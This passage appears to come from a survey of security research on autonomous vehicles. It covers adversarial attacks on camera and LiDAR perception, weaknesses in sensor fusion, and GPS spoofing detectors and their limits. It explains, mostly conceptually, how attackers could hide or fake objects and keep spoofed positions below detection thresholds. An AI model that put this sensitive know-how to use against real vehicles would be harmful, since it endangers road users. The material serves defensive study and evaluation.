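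Better shielding and filters could reduce the effect, at some extra cost. Jin and colleagues suggest stricter interference tests for LiDARs. They reported the problem to Ouster and RoboSense but do not mention a response. The shutdown attack worked on RoboSense's M1 but not on the newer M1P, which the team takes as a sign that later models handle serious faults better.

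## Whether a sensor error reaches the vehicle's driving, 2021–2026

A false sensor reading doesn't necessarily make a car crash. The camera may still show a pedestrian who is missing from the LiDAR scan. Even if the camera data doesn't rule out a false object, the tracking software may discard it after one frame, or the planner may ignore it because it isn't in the car's path. In the Autoware trials, false LiDAR data made a small vehicle stop or hit an obstacle, but its software detected obstacles with LiDAR alone.

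Many studies measure only the effect on detection. *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, by Liao, Yan and colleagues, simulated electromagnetic interference with car cameras. In clear weather, severe interference cut one network's average precision for traffic objects from 0.755 to 0.250, while its score for marking the drivable road fell only from 0.908 to 0.790. The study didn't feed the network's output into driving software, so it doesn't show whether a car would have braked, swerved or carried on.

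### Three ways to combine a camera and a LiDAR

Early fusion merges the measurements before a network interprets them. For example, the software can project each LiDAR point onto the camera image and attach the colour at that spot. In middle fusion, one network extracts features from the image, another extracts features from the point cloud, and a third detects objects from both sets of features. In late fusion, the camera and LiDAR software each produce a list of objects, and a set of rules or another network merges the lists. Researchers draw these boundaries differently. *The Next Frontier in AV Security*, by Khan, Islam and Hasan, gives a formula for early fusion that joins learned features, which others would call middle fusion.

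To merge two lists, the software has to work out which entries refer to the same object. It projects the LiDAR detector's box onto the image and compares it with the camera's box:

IoU = area covered by both boxes / area covered by either box

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 100 pixels wide and 80 high, and one is 20 pixels further right, they share 6,400 pixels and cover 9,600, so their IoU is 0.67. With a threshold of 0.5, the software treats the two boxes as the same object.

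How the software treats objects that only one sensor detects affects which attacks work. If it keeps them, an attacker has to fool both sensors to hide a car, but only one to create a false car. If it discards them, the reverse is true.

Redundancy helps most when the sensors fail independently. If the camera and the LiDAR each miss a pedestrian in 10% of frames, and their failures are independent, both will miss the pedestrian in only 1% of frames. An attacker therefore looks for something that makes both fail at once.

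### One object that both sensors miss

In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao, Wang and colleagues used an object's shape to hide it from both sensors. A sticker changes the camera image but has little effect on a LiDAR scan, whereas a change of shape affects both.

In this white-box attack on both networks, the team started with a 3D model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone. A computer shifted the points on its surface by up to two centimetres in each direction, simulated the resulting image and LiDAR scan, and adjusted the shape again to make both networks less likely to detect it. The team counted an attack as successful only if both networks missed the object, so no rule for merging the networks' lists of detected objects could have recovered it.

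The tests covered four pairs of networks from the open-source systems Apollo and Autoware, using 100 KITTI scenes for each object. The software could detect the unaltered object seven metres ahead in every scene. Both networks in each pair missed the altered cone and bench every time, and missed an altered toy car in 91% to 97% of scenes. Random changes of about the same average size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes, so the attack's success came from the optimisation. An object designed for one pair of networks also worked against the other pairs about 75% of the time.

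The physical evidence is more limited. The team 3D-printed a 75-centimetre cube and drove around it in a car with a 64-layer LiDAR. Apollo's LiDAR network detected an ordinary box of the same size in 85% of frames, but detected the printed cube in one of 108. The team then lost access to the car, so they tested the camera and LiDAR together on a model road, using a cone less than one-sixth of full size. The software detected the normal cone at 19 of 20 positions and the altered one at two.

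In a simulator, Apollo drove towards the altered cone at 30 km/h and hit it in all 100 runs, but stopped for the normal cone every time. The error reached the car's driving because both networks missed the cone in every frame, so the later software had no detection it could use to correct the mistake. Hitting a light plastic cone does little harm, so the danger the team described depends on the cone being heavy or hiding something sharp.

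Cao and colleagues tested only late fusion with fixed rules, and their system had no radar. Of the simple defences they tried, smoothing the sensor data worked best, reducing the attack's success rate to 66%. Retraining a camera network on altered objects reduced it to 69% when the object was a bench. *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* later extended this kind of attack to radar.

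### False points behind a real car

An attacker can also defeat camera-LiDAR fusion without interfering with the camera. Hallyburton and colleagues first tried the patterns of up to 200 false points that had fooled LiDAR-only detectors. The attack generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of the four fused detectors they tested, because the image showed no car where the false points were. The fourth, EPNet, was easier to fool, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

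The team then exploited the camera's inability to measure distance directly. In a simple camera model, an object's width in the image is

w = f·W/Z

where W is its real width, Z its distance and f a constant of the camera. A car 1.8 metres wide at a distance of 25 metres looks as wide as an object 2.3 metres wide at 32 metres. False points seven metres behind the car therefore fall inside the camera's box for the real car, and the image doesn't contradict them. The space that the box covers at all distances is a pyramid with its top cut off, called a frustum, so the team named this the frustum attack.

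In one example, a real car at 25 metres had 238 LiDAR points, and the team added 20 false points in a random pattern seven metres behind it. The fused detector reported a car at the false points and none at the real position. It allows only one object for each box in the image, so the false car replaced the real one.

The team simulated more than 75 million attacks on KITTI data, against four fused detectors and three that used only LiDAR. For each car, the researchers tried many numbers of points and many distances, from ten metres in front of the car to 30 metres behind it. They counted a car as "attackable" if at least one combination produced a false object. Nearly 100% of cars 15 to 40 metres away were attackable, but this isn't the share of attacks that succeeded. An attacker on the road could not try every combination, although the team found that success depended more on staying inside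 the frustum than on the exact pattern. With the best choice of distance and number of points, the attack could also make every detector except EPNet miss half of the real cars at 35 metres.

The attack also got past two earlier defences, CARLO and SVF. CARLO detects a false car by the laser pulses that pass through it, but here the real car in front blocks those pulses. At least 92% of the successful attacks still worked against CARLO, and about 90% against SVF.

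A spoofer can get into position by driving in the same lane as the target vehicle, ahead of the car between them. The team used a real laser to move a cluster of points back and forth behind a parked car, but both the spoofer and the LiDAR were stationary. The LiDAR was a VLP-16, which doesn't randomise its timing. Randomisation should affect a random cluster less than a carefully shaped fake car, but the random clusters in the simulations typically varied by only ten centimetres in distance, while the typical timing error of a newer sensor such as the Helios is equivalent to about 75 centimetres.

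### Attacking one input of a fused network

With early or middle fusion, false data from one sensor can also outweigh correct data from the other. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) tested this by attacking the camera, which usually contributes less than the LiDAR to three-dimensional detection. The paper describes an optimised patch that, when attached to a vehicle, stops a fused network from detecting that vehicle even though the LiDAR data are correct.

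Suppose, as a simple linear example, that the network adds a LiDAR contribution of 3 to a camera contribution of 1 and reports a car if the total is above 2. Without the camera, the total would be 3 and the network would still report the car. But if a patch can change the camera's contribution to −2, the total falls to 1 and the network misses the car. A sensor's usual influence therefore doesn't limit its influence under attack. Late fusion that kept every LiDAR detection would still have found this car.

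Khan, Islam and Hasan simulated an attack on both sensors, using an infrared laser against the camera and false points against the LiDAR. They report that coordinated signals can produce a convincing false object. Because the attack was entirely digital, they didn't test whether an attacker could keep the two signals aligned on a moving car. Only a few of the 48 studies they reviewed involved attacks on sensor fusion.

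Better detectors may not solve the problem. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark that adds LiDAR attacks to real driving sequences, found that stronger models handle missing points better but are more easily fooled by false ones. Sato and colleagues had earlier found a similar trade-off between versions of one detector trained on different data.

### What an error needs in order to spread

Zhang and colleagues examined 121 papers from 2015 to 2025 to find out which attacks could affect a vehicle's driving. For each attack, they drew a graph tracing the false signal through the software to a result such as braking or a collision. Each link in the graph has a condition. For example, the false LiDAR data must outweigh the camera data in the fusion step. Two specialists drew each graph separately and then settled their differences.

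These graphs record expert judgement and do not give the probability of a crash. The team asked 15 other researchers to check graphs of papers they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each measure, but only 53% approved of how the graphs handled uncertainty.

Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, researchers had tested four under sensor fusion. The other 55 may still work on cars with several sensors, but their published success rates don't show how often they would.

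Zhang and colleagues identify three properties that often determine whether an error spreads. One is precision, or how closely the attacker can produce the intended error. A false car meant to block the lane has little effect if it appears three metres to the side. Weather, sensor noise and poor knowledge of the target all reduce precision, and an optimised pattern of LiDAR points may look quite different when a real laser produces it.

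Continuity is the ability to keep an error going from frame to frame. A tracker can ignore a brief error but has more trouble with a persistent one. Suppose it uses a Kalman filter with a constant gain of 0.2, and a false detection places a car two metres from its real position. One such detection shifts the estimate by 40 centimetres, and a correct one in the next frame reduces the error to 32. If the false detections continue for ten frames, the error is

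2 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 1.8 metres

A tracker may reject a sudden two-metre jump as an outlier, so an attacker might have to introduce it gradually.

The third property is the distance between the vehicle and the false or missing object. A false car usually has to be close to make the vehicle brake hard, but close objects are difficult to fake. A car 1.8 metres wide spans about 20 degrees of a LiDAR's view at five metres and 3.4 degrees at 30 metres. The closer car also returns many more points and fills more of the camera image. Zhang and colleagues conclude that creating a false object within five metres remains difficult against modern sensors and good detectors. Physical objects used to hide something from LiDAR have worked at five metres on some sensors, but became less effective at closer range.

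### How later software can absorb an error

Laboratory success rates for attacks overstate the danger when the rest of the software corrects the error. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested three attacks that hide objects such as stop signs and pedestrians from cameras, using four detectors together with tracking, planning and control. It found that limitations in the attacks' design kept them from reliably affecting a car's driving. It also proposed an attack that takes the whole system into account, so its results don't mean that such software is safe.

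Real driving systems also have safeguards that simple research versions leave out. Researchers had previously fooled a neural network that Apollo uses to predict other vehicles' paths. According to Zhang and colleagues, Apollo relies on this network only if the other vehicle is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise, Apollo bases its prediction mainly on the lane. It also smooths an object's past movement before predicting its path, and may make no prediction for a slow object.

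A 2024 attack placed objects around a parked car, causing small detection errors that made the car appear to move. The prediction software then forecast that the car would drive into the road, and in the experiment this made the autonomous vehicle brake hard unnecessarily. Zhang and colleagues argue that the attack would not work on Apollo, because Apollo would not predict a path for a parked car. They base this on Apollo's design and do not report a test.

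A less reassuring reason why a sensor error might have no effect is that the driving software may not avoid real collisions either. Hallyburton and colleagues wanted to test how Apollo would respond to a false car placed behind a real one, but found that Apollo could hardly take evasive action at all. It barely reacted even when they gave it correct data about a car heading straight towards it.

### How later software can make an error worse

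Tracking and prediction can also make brief detection errors more serious. Hallyburton and colleagues showed this with recorded data from a junction, where a real car was standing 35 metres away. They added ten clusters of 65 points over two seconds, each closer to the attacked vehicle than the last. The detector found eight of them, and the tracker accepted all eight as one moving car. By the end, the software was predicting a collision just over a second away.

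In a motorway example, the team gradually moved false points away from a car that stayed a constant distance ahead. After five frames, or one second, the tracker estimated that the car was accelerating away. The team expected adaptive cruise control to accelerate the following vehicle in response, but did not test this.

The team tested false points in front of a car that Apollo was following, and Apollo braked hard and stopped in its lane. The team had altered recorded sensor data, run Apollo on it and replayed the resulting commands in a simulator. Because the recording was fixed, Apollo's braking could not change the later sensor data the way it would on the road.

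Zhang and colleagues demonstrated three more ways for errors to grow, using nuScenes data and standard research software for detection, tracking and prediction. In one, they alternated the label of a nearby vehicle between "car" and "motorcycle". The tracker handles each type separately, so it started a new track for the motorcycle. After half a second, it deleted the car's track, including the record of the car's movement. The new track was too short for the prediction software to use, so the car had no predicted path. An attacker could cause this by making the detector mislabel the car at the right moments, without having to hide it.

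In another demonstration, they delayed the LiDAR data by one second before combining them with current camera images. A car travelling at 10 m/s moves ten metres in that time, so the data from the two sensors can show the same object in different positions. The fused detector, BEVFusion, misplaced some objects and missed others, including a vehicle ten metres ahead. BEVFusion is particularly sensitive to late LiDAR data. Other researchers have reported attacks that delay detection by more than eight seconds in some cases.

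In the remaining demonstration, a position error of less than a metre made another vehicle appear likely to accelerate towards the car. If such an error changes over time, prediction can enlarge it. For example, if the error grows by 30 centimetres in half a second, the other vehicle appears to move 0.6 m/s faster than it does. After five seconds, its predicted position is wrong by three metres, almost the width of a lane.

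The researchers inserted all three errors in software rather than sending false signals to a sensor, and no planner reacted to the results. Their research software also lacked the safeguards they describe in Apollo, such as smoothing, which might reduce the false speed. But Apollo and Autoware use an object's type in tracking, so the label attack exploits a feature of more complete systems too.

An attack's effect may therefore bear little relation to its success rate per frame. Suppose a tracker confirms an obstacle only after detecting it in three consecutive frames, and the car has 20 frames in which to react. If an attack has a 50% chance of hiding the obstacle in each frame, independently of the others, the chance that the tracker never confirms it is about 21%. If the attack has a 90% chance per frame, that figure rises to 98%. In reality, failures tend to come in groups, which would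 change both results.

The second case resembles Sato and colleagues' simulation with the Helios, in which occasional detections did not prevent a collision. Tracking is unlikely to help against attacks that hide an object almost continuously. For attacks that are intermittent, or that were tested on only one of a car's sensors, the published rate is a poor guide to crash risk.

### Driving systems based on one network

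Zhang and colleagues leave out end-to-end systems, which use a single network. These systems may have no separate tracker to filter out a brief error, but many still contain ordinary control software and fixed rules.

In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested three complete driving programs, TCP, NEAT and Rails, in the CARLA driving simulator. They placed printed patterns on a simulated road and optimised them with full knowledge of each program's neural network, but not of its other software. All three cars stopped for patterns designed to make them stop. The TCP car did so in each of three repeated trials, but did not stop for a pattern of random noise.

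Steering was much harder to attack. The patterns made TCP's network aim towards the opposite lane, but the car stayed in its own. TCP and NEAT compare the direction of the planned path with the direction to the next point on a GPS route, and steer towards that point if the two differ too much. When the researchers switched this rule off, TCP left its lane. NEAT still followed a bend correctly, probably because its steering controller smoothed out the false change in direction. The researchers calculated that the GPS rule alone made a steering attack on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

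Their attacks covered only two places in that town, and none of the programs runs on a commercial car. Still, the experiment shows why an error in a network's output can be a poor measure of danger. *UniAda* (2026) attacked three end-to-end systems by making the same barely visible change to every camera image. It increased their steering errors by 2.9 to 8.6 degrees more than the best earlier method did. Rules like those in TCP might remove much of that error before it reached the wheels.

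A closed-loop test can measure whether a sensor error changes how the car drives, because the car's movements affect what its sensors record next. *AD²* (2026) reports that researchers have done very few such tests of attacks on end-to-end driving. Its own closed-loop tests used blur caused by sound, electromagnetic distortion of the image, and small digital changes that create false objects. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) found that the end-to-end models UniAD and VAD drove considerably worse when surrounding vehicles behaved dangerously. That test involved no false sensor data, but it suggests such models have little margin for error in difficult traffic.

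All of these attacks on end-to-end systems targeted cameras. Wong and colleagues assumed that the attacker could not alter the GPS or LiDAR data, and left programs that combine cameras with LiDAR for later work. The rule that protected TCP and NEAT from misleading images depends on a correct GPS position. If the next point on the route is ten metres straight ahead and false signals shift the car's GPS position two metres sideways, the calculated direction to that point changes by about 11 degrees. An attacker might then use the rule to steer the car off course, even though its camera and neural network are working correctly.

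## Detecting GPS spoofing from the vehicle's own data, 2020–2026

By 2026, criminals were falsifying vehicle positions on American roads to hide cargo theft, not to steer self-driving cars. NBC News reported in October that thieves had stolen more than $100 million of data-centre freight since June. RNTF, which campaigns for alternatives to GPS, reposted Ars Technica's summary of the report as *Highway thieves are spoofing GPS to steal millions in data center-bound cargo* (2026). According to the summary, the thieves took over trucking companies' online accounts, bid on real shipments and had the goods transferred to a driver working with them. In one of the largest thefts, they also spoofed the tracking coordinates so that nobody monitoring the shipment would notice.

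This deceived cargo trackers, not driving software, and it may not have involved a false radio signal. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* refers to "GPS signal spoofing" in its account of the NBC story, but "spoofed coordinates" could also mean that the thieves changed the coordinates after a receiver had computed them correctly. Such thieves often have the access to do that. IC3 (2026), the FBI's internet crime centre, describes gangs using remote-access software to control carriers' computers. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking mentions stolen logins for tracking portals alongside GPS spoofing, which it calls a common tactic.

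Nobody seems to know how common GPS spoofing is. The Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation has no figures for the United States, which has no wide-area system for detecting GPS interference. In 2020 the Mexican government estimated that thieves used a GPS interference device in 85% of cargo thefts, but that figure includes jammers.

### Evidence in the signal

A receiver can check the signal for signs of spoofing, such as unusual strength, an odd Doppler shift or a second peak when it matches the satellite's code. It can also check whether the measured distances fit together. With six satellites and four unknowns, the receiver has two more measurements than it needs, so if one distance is wrong by 100 metres, no position will fit all six. However, this check misses a spoofer who calculates all six distances from the same false position, because those distances fit together.

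*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* describes other limits of these checks. Reflections from buildings make the signal strength fluctuate in cities, which causes false alarms. Measuring the direction of each signal works better, because a single spoofer's signals all come from the same direction, while the satellites are spread across the sky. But this requires several synchronised antennas, which many vehicles lack.

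Researchers have trained models to combine such clues. *GNSS/GPS Spoofing and Jamming Identification Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning* (Ghanbarzadeh, Soleimani and Soleimani, 2025) used a dataset with 13 measurements for each signal, including Doppler shift, distance and signal-to-noise ratio. The genuine signals were recorded on a vehicle driving at up to 60 mph, to imitate a drone in flight, and at three fixed positions on buildings, to imitate one hovering.

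The dataset simulates attacks at three levels of skill. In the simplest, the false signals are too strong and not synchronised with the satellites. In the intermediate attack, the spoofer knows the target's position and keeps the Doppler shift and distances within normal ranges. In the most advanced, the attacker controls several synchronised antennas. A model trained to recognise excess power and abnormal Doppler shifts may detect the first kind and still miss the others. Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues' headline accuracy of about 99% is for jamming, not spoofing.

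### Authentication

Galileo's authentication service is called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). The satellite adds a tag to its data, computed with a secret key, and publishes the key about 30 seconds later. A receiver that has stored the data and the tag can then check that they match. A forger can't compute a valid tag before the key is public, and the receiver rejects new tags made with that key afterwards. The receiver therefore needs its own approximate time to determine whether a tag arrived before the key was published.

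Galileo's authentication service was operational in 2026, but according to the vision-language paper, most autonomous vehicles on the road had older hardware that could not use it. The service authenticates only Galileo's messages, so a receiver that combines Galileo with GPS still takes unauthenticated data from the GPS satellites.

Even with compatible hardware, OSNMA protects only part of the position calculation. It shows that the satellite's stated position is genuine, but the receiver calculates its distance from the satellite using the signal's arrival time, which OSNMA's authentication tag doesn't cover. If an attacker records a genuine signal and retransmits it late, the tag is still valid but the measured distance increases. If every satellite's signal is equally late, the receiver treats the delay as an error in its own clock and computes the position of the attacker's antenna.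 Different delays for different satellites can produce other false positions.

OSNMA makes such replays somewhat harder to hide. An attacker can't predict the new tags and keys, so the replayed copies reach the receiver slightly late. Chimera, the experimental American scheme, would protect the distance measurement as well. Neither scheme would prevent jamming or help a freight company if thieves changed the coordinates in its tracking system.

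### Comparing the position with the vehicle's movement

The remaining kind of evidence requires no new satellite signals or antennas. A car measures its own speed and rate of turn, so its software can estimate how far it has moved since the last GNSS position and compare:

r = Δp_GNSS − Δp_motion

Here Δp_GNSS is the movement between two reported positions, Δp_motion is the movement that the car's own sensors indicate, and r is the difference between them. Suppose a car drives due north at 15 m/s. If GNSS reports that it has moved 15 metres north and half a metre east in one second, r is half a metre to the east. Either an attack or noise could cause this difference.

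Dasgupta, Rahman and colleagues proposed a learned version of this comparison in 2020. They trained a recurrent neural network, which retains information from earlier readings, to predict the next shift in position from in-vehicle sensors. Their 2022 version added a separate check on turns. Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection*, object that both checks mainly detect disagreements above a threshold and don't model how a weak disagreement builds up.

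GPS-IDS, which Abrar and colleagues introduced in 2024, starts from a physical model of how a vehicle moves. In the simplest model of this sort, the rate of turn is

ω = v·tan δ/L

where v is the speed, δ the steering angle and L the distance between the axles. At 10 m/s, with the wheels turned five degrees and 2.7 metres between the axles, a car should turn by about 19 degrees a second. If its GPS track bends at a very different rate, something is wrong. GPS-IDS adds GPS navigation to a vehicle model and feeds the resulting features to a classifier.

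Abrar's team also released a public dataset, AV-GPS, of normal and spoofed driving. Its three parts contain 62,042, 6,890 and 636 readings. Sabir and colleagues rebuilt GPS-IDS with five different classifiers and trained it on the first part. Depending on the classifier, it flagged an average of 38% to 68% of normal readings as spoofed across the three parts, which would make it useless on a road. But these are reconstructions by a rival team, and the tiny third part counts equally with the other two in the average.

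### An adaptive threshold

A slow attack can keep each false step below a fixed detection threshold. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) tries to prevent this by adjusting the threshold to recent data. A small neural network uses ten successive readings of speed, heading and elapsed time to predict how far the car has moved in each direction, and the software compares this prediction with GPS.

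DBSCAN is an algorithm that finds dense clusters of points and treats isolated ones as noise. The team's version has only one cluster, "normal", so it amounts to an outlier test. It raises an alarm when

|x − μ| > 5σ

where x is the latest disagreement, and μ and σ are the running mean and standard deviation of the disagreements it has accepted as normal.

In practice this threshold hardly adapts. It starts with statistics from 120,000 clean readings, so each new reading has very little weight. A run of 1,000 readings in a row that were off by four standard deviations would raise the threshold by only about 6%. This makes it hard for an attacker to loosen the threshold gradually, but it also means the method works much like a lower fixed threshold.

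The team tested the system on Honda's recordings of ordinary driving around San Francisco, with false positions added in software. In 25 simulated attacks of each type, the system caught all the false readings when the attack falsified the car's route, and about 99% when it made a moving car seem stationary or a stationary one seem to move. The system wrongly flagged 1.4% of normal readings in the route test and none in the others.

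For the gradual attack, the team moved the position 1.41 metres at a time for 101 steps, keeping each step below an older fixed threshold of 1.79 metres. The adaptive version again caught every false reading. However, the network makes one prediction for every ten readings, and the recordings have 100 readings a second. If each step lasted one prediction, the false position was moving away from the true one at 14 m/s, or about 50 km/h, which is too fast to be a slow drift.

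The figures for this test also can't all be right. Accuracy must lie between the share of attacks correctly flagged and the share of normal readings correctly passed, but the paper reports 98.38% accuracy, with 100% of attacks flagged and 99.18% of normal readings passed. If the last figure is correct, the system wrongly flags 0.82% of normal readings, which at ten comparisons a second would average one false alarm about every 12 seconds. The paper doesn't report the detection delay. The GPS data came from a high-precision system, and an ordinary car's receiver would be noisier.

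### Comparing the view with the route

The 2026 vision-language paper uses a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text together, to check whether the car's movement matches its GPS track. The model receives up to 12 images from the front camera, covering four seconds, and a sentence giving the change in speed, acceleration and rate of turn. It chooses between "straight", "stopped", "turning left" and "turning right", and the software compares its choice with the manoeuvre in the GPS track.

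The team trained two such models on 820 clips of attack-free driving in Tokyo, then tested them on its own drives in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, where cars use the other side of the road. Both recognised the manoeuvre 95% of the time, up from 23% and 32% before training. Without the images, the trained models were right 82% and 86% of the time.

To simulate attacks, the team edited the recorded GPS tracks. They mirrored ten left or right turns and matched the results to real roads, and both models detected all ten false tracks. Both also detected all 20 clips in which the edited track showed a stationary car creeping forward. When the team froze the reported position of a moving car, one model detected the attack in 56 of 60 clips and the other in 53.

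These numbers are small, and the clips may not be independent. The team cut its recordings into overlapping clips that start a third of a second apart, so 60 clips could come from as little as 24 seconds of driving. The paper gives no false-alarm rate. One model mislabeled 17% of clips of a car going straight, but the system raises an alarm only after repeated disagreement, which would remove some of these errors.

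It is also unclear how much the language model contributes. For the frozen and creeping positions, the software first compares the GPS speed with the car's own speed sensor and calls the model only to confirm a persistent mismatch, by which time the simple comparison has already found the attack. A gyroscope can likewise distinguish a left turn from a right one. The camera is mainly useful as a second check if the motion sensors are faulty.

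Each call to the model for a second opinion took about half a second on a data-centre processor and used 14 to 16 gigabytes of memory. Because the software called the model for only 14% of clips, the average time per clip fell to about 70 milliseconds. These figures cover only computing time. The paper doesn't report the delay between the start of an attack and the alarm.

The system does not cover slow drift, because a car 50 centimetres to one side of its reported position is still going straight. The team suggests combining the model with lane detection, the approach used in the 2023 lane-line defence.

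### Adding up weak evidence

Sabir and colleagues designed their detector for slow drift. It first scales the disagreement r by its normal uncertainty and squares it to get a single number, e. It then keeps a running total of the excess:

q = e − μ − κ

new total = max(0, ρ·old total + q)

Here μ is the typical value of e in normal driving, κ is a tolerance, and the factor ρ, at most 1, reduces the weight of old evidence. With μ = 1.4, κ = 0.6 and ρ = 1, a single glitch with e = 6 raises the total to 4, and seven normal readings bring it back to zero. A weak attack with e = 3 adds only 1 per reading, but the total reaches 20 after 20 readings.

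A neural network receives this total, the current disagreement and how fast the disagreement is changing. It multiplies signals representing these three inputs, which emphasises cases where all of them indicate spoofing. The network is called "liquid" because its memory responds faster or slower depending on the evidence. The system raises an alarm once the network's estimated probability of spoofing has been at least 60% for eight readings in a row.

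The team trained it on one portion of AV-GPS and tested it on the rest:

| Test data | False readings flagged | Normal readings flagged | Attacks detected | Average delay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Part 1, held-out drives | 84.8% | 0.3% | 100% | 3.5 s |
| Part 2 | 95.4% | 1.3% | 75% | 19 s |
| Part 3 | 83.0% | 12.7% | 100% | 35 s |

The 3.5-second delay in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because it is probably just the time that eight readings take. A weakened version of the detector, which flagged 98% of normal readings, had the same delay. If so, the full detector crossed its threshold almost as soon as each attack began, which suggests that these attacks were not very gradual.

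On the other two parts, the neural network was slower and less reliable. Part 3 is a single drive with two attacks, and the network took 16 and 54 seconds to detect them. It also raised two false alarms in 231 normal readings, which probably cover a few minutes of driving. A conventional detector based on a Kalman filter found the same attacks after 22 and 29 seconds, with no false alarms. One drive is too little data to show which detector is better, but the results give no reason to prefer the neural network.

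A delay of 35 seconds may also be too long, since FusionRipper's successful attacks took less than that on average.

The paper's best evidence shows that the running total helps, though statisticians were using running totals to detect small changes long before neural networks. Without the running total, the detector flagged only 12% of false readings on the held-out drives, missed half of the attacks and took 166 seconds to find the rest. Without information on how the disagreement was changing, it flagged 33% of normal readings.

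### Why most alarms could be false

Even a detector that looks excellent in a test can be almost always wrong when it raises an alarm, because spoofing is rare. Let p be the share of driving minutes with an attack, d the chance of an alarm in such a minute, and f the chance of an alarm in a normal one. The share of alarms that are real is

d·p/(d·p + f·(1 − p))

Suppose spoofing occurs in one minute out of 10,000, and the detector catches 99% of attacks with a 1% false-alarm rate. In a million minutes there are 100 minutes of spoofing, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also raises an alarm in 9,999 of the 999,900 normal minutes, so only 99 of 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are real.

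The rate of one spoofed minute in 10,000 is an assumption, and probably far too high for most roads. If spoofing is ten times rarer, only about 0.1% of alarms are real. For half of the alarms to be real at the original rate, the detector could raise no more than one false alarm in about 10,000 minutes, or 167 hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take roughly 500 hours of varied driving without a false alarm, whereas the 120,000 clean readings behind the adaptive threshold cover only 20 minutes.

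Most of the published false-alarm rates are also given per reading rather than per minute. A rate of 1% per reading can mean several false alarms a minute or one long false alarm every few hours, which would affect a passenger very differently.

How much a false alarm matters depends on how the car responds. If it brakes to a stop, as the lane-line defence does, even one false alarm a week would be hard to accept on a motorway. If it only ignores GNSS for ten seconds and relies on LiDAR and its motion sensors, a false alarm does very little harm on a well-mapped street. It would do more harm on an open road, where LiDAR has few features to match. An attacker could then trigger alarms deliberately to deprive the car of satellite positioning.

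### Staying under the threshold

The tests described so far used attacks fixed in advance. An attacker who knows how the detector works can choose false positions to evade it, and each of these designs is somewhat vulnerable to this.

The adaptive threshold method checks each reading separately and doesn't add up successive steps. If five standard deviations came to one metre, a series of 90-centimetre steps would pass. The vision-language model can't detect a false track that has the same turns and stops as the real one, even if the false track follows a parallel road.

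Sabir and colleagues' running total is harder to evade, but it also has a tolerance. Suppose readings come every half second and the total excludes disagreements of up to ten centimetres. The false position can then drift 20 centimetres a second without adding to the total. After four and a half seconds the error is 90 centimetres, enough to take a car off a local road if its localisation follows GNSS.

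Squaring the disagreement makes this worse because it discards the direction. If the software adds the errors with their signs, random ones partly cancel out, while a steady drift accumulates. After 100 readings, random errors of ten centimetres add up to about one metre, but a constant drift of ten centimetres per reading adds up to ten metres. The neural network does receive the signed disagreements and might have learned to add them, but the team didn't test this. The car's own motion estimate also drifts, which limits how long such a sum stays useful.

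Unlike the lane-line defence, the three newer detectors come with no calculation of what an attacker could achieve without triggering the alarm. The adaptive-threshold paper uses spoofing steps small enough to pass the old fixed threshold, but doesn't optimise them against the new adaptive one. The vision-language paper leaves adversarially optimised spoofing to future work. Its conclusion claims that an attack on GNSS and the camera together "would fail", but the paper puts such attacks outside its scope and tests none.

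One study, the 2025 proposal that uses a motion sensor hidden on the vehicle, did design an attack to evade this kind of check. Its false GNSS track agrees with the car's accelerations, so a detector that compares only those would find little discrepancy. Sabir and colleagues assume that the attacker can't manipulate the car's motion sensors, but this attacker only needs to measure the car's movements with the hidden sensor.

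## Defences that compare or combine sensors, 2020–2026

A car with two sensors needs a rule for when they disagree. Suppose a camera and a LiDAR each miss a pedestrian in 10% of frames, independently of each other. If the software accepts a report from either sensor, it misses pedestrians in only 1% of frames, but a single false report is enough to fake an object. If it requires both reports, an attacker who controls one sensor can't fake an object with that sensor alone, but the car misses real pedestrians in 1 − 0.9² = 19% of frames.

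A third sensor, such as radar, allows a majority vote. If it also misses 10% of pedestrians, at least two of the three miss one in

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

of frames. A false object that appears in only one sensor loses the vote. Removal attacks are harder to resist, because if an attacker blinds one sensor, both of the others must detect the pedestrian, and the miss rate goes back up to 19%. More generally, outvoting f false sensors takes at least 2f + 1 sensors, so a car would need five to tolerate two.

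### When sensors fail together

Real sensors don't fail independently. Suppose the camera and the LiDAR each miss the pedestrian in 10% of frames, including 5% in which heavy rain makes both miss. If their other failures are independent, both miss the pedestrian in about 5.3% of frames, instead of the 1% expected if all their failures were independent. An attacker can make this overlap much larger. By creating the same false object in two of three sensors, the attacker wins every majority vote, however rarely those sensors agree on a false object in normal driving.

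*Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) simulated a coordinated attack on camera and LiDAR data in 400 KITTI scenes. Khan and Hasan pasted a car or pedestrian into the camera image and added matching LiDAR points at the same place, 20 to 40 metres ahead. The detector reported the false object in 85.5% of scenes. They made both changes in software, without sending false signals to real sensors. Their detector relied on PointPillars, originally a LiDAR-only network, so it is unclear from the success rate how much the false image contributed.

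### Looking for shadows in the LiDAR scan

Some checks need only one sensor because they compare its data with what physics predicts. A solid object blocks laser pulses and leaves an empty region behind it, called a shadow. CARLO checks for pulses passing through a detected car. *Shadow-Catcher*, by Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020), checks the space behind the object instead, which also works for pedestrians and cyclists. The researchers found a shadow behind 98% of objects in 120 KITTI scenes.

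Their software draws lines from the LiDAR past the edges of the detected box to find the sides of the shadow. Its length is

l = d·h/(H − h)

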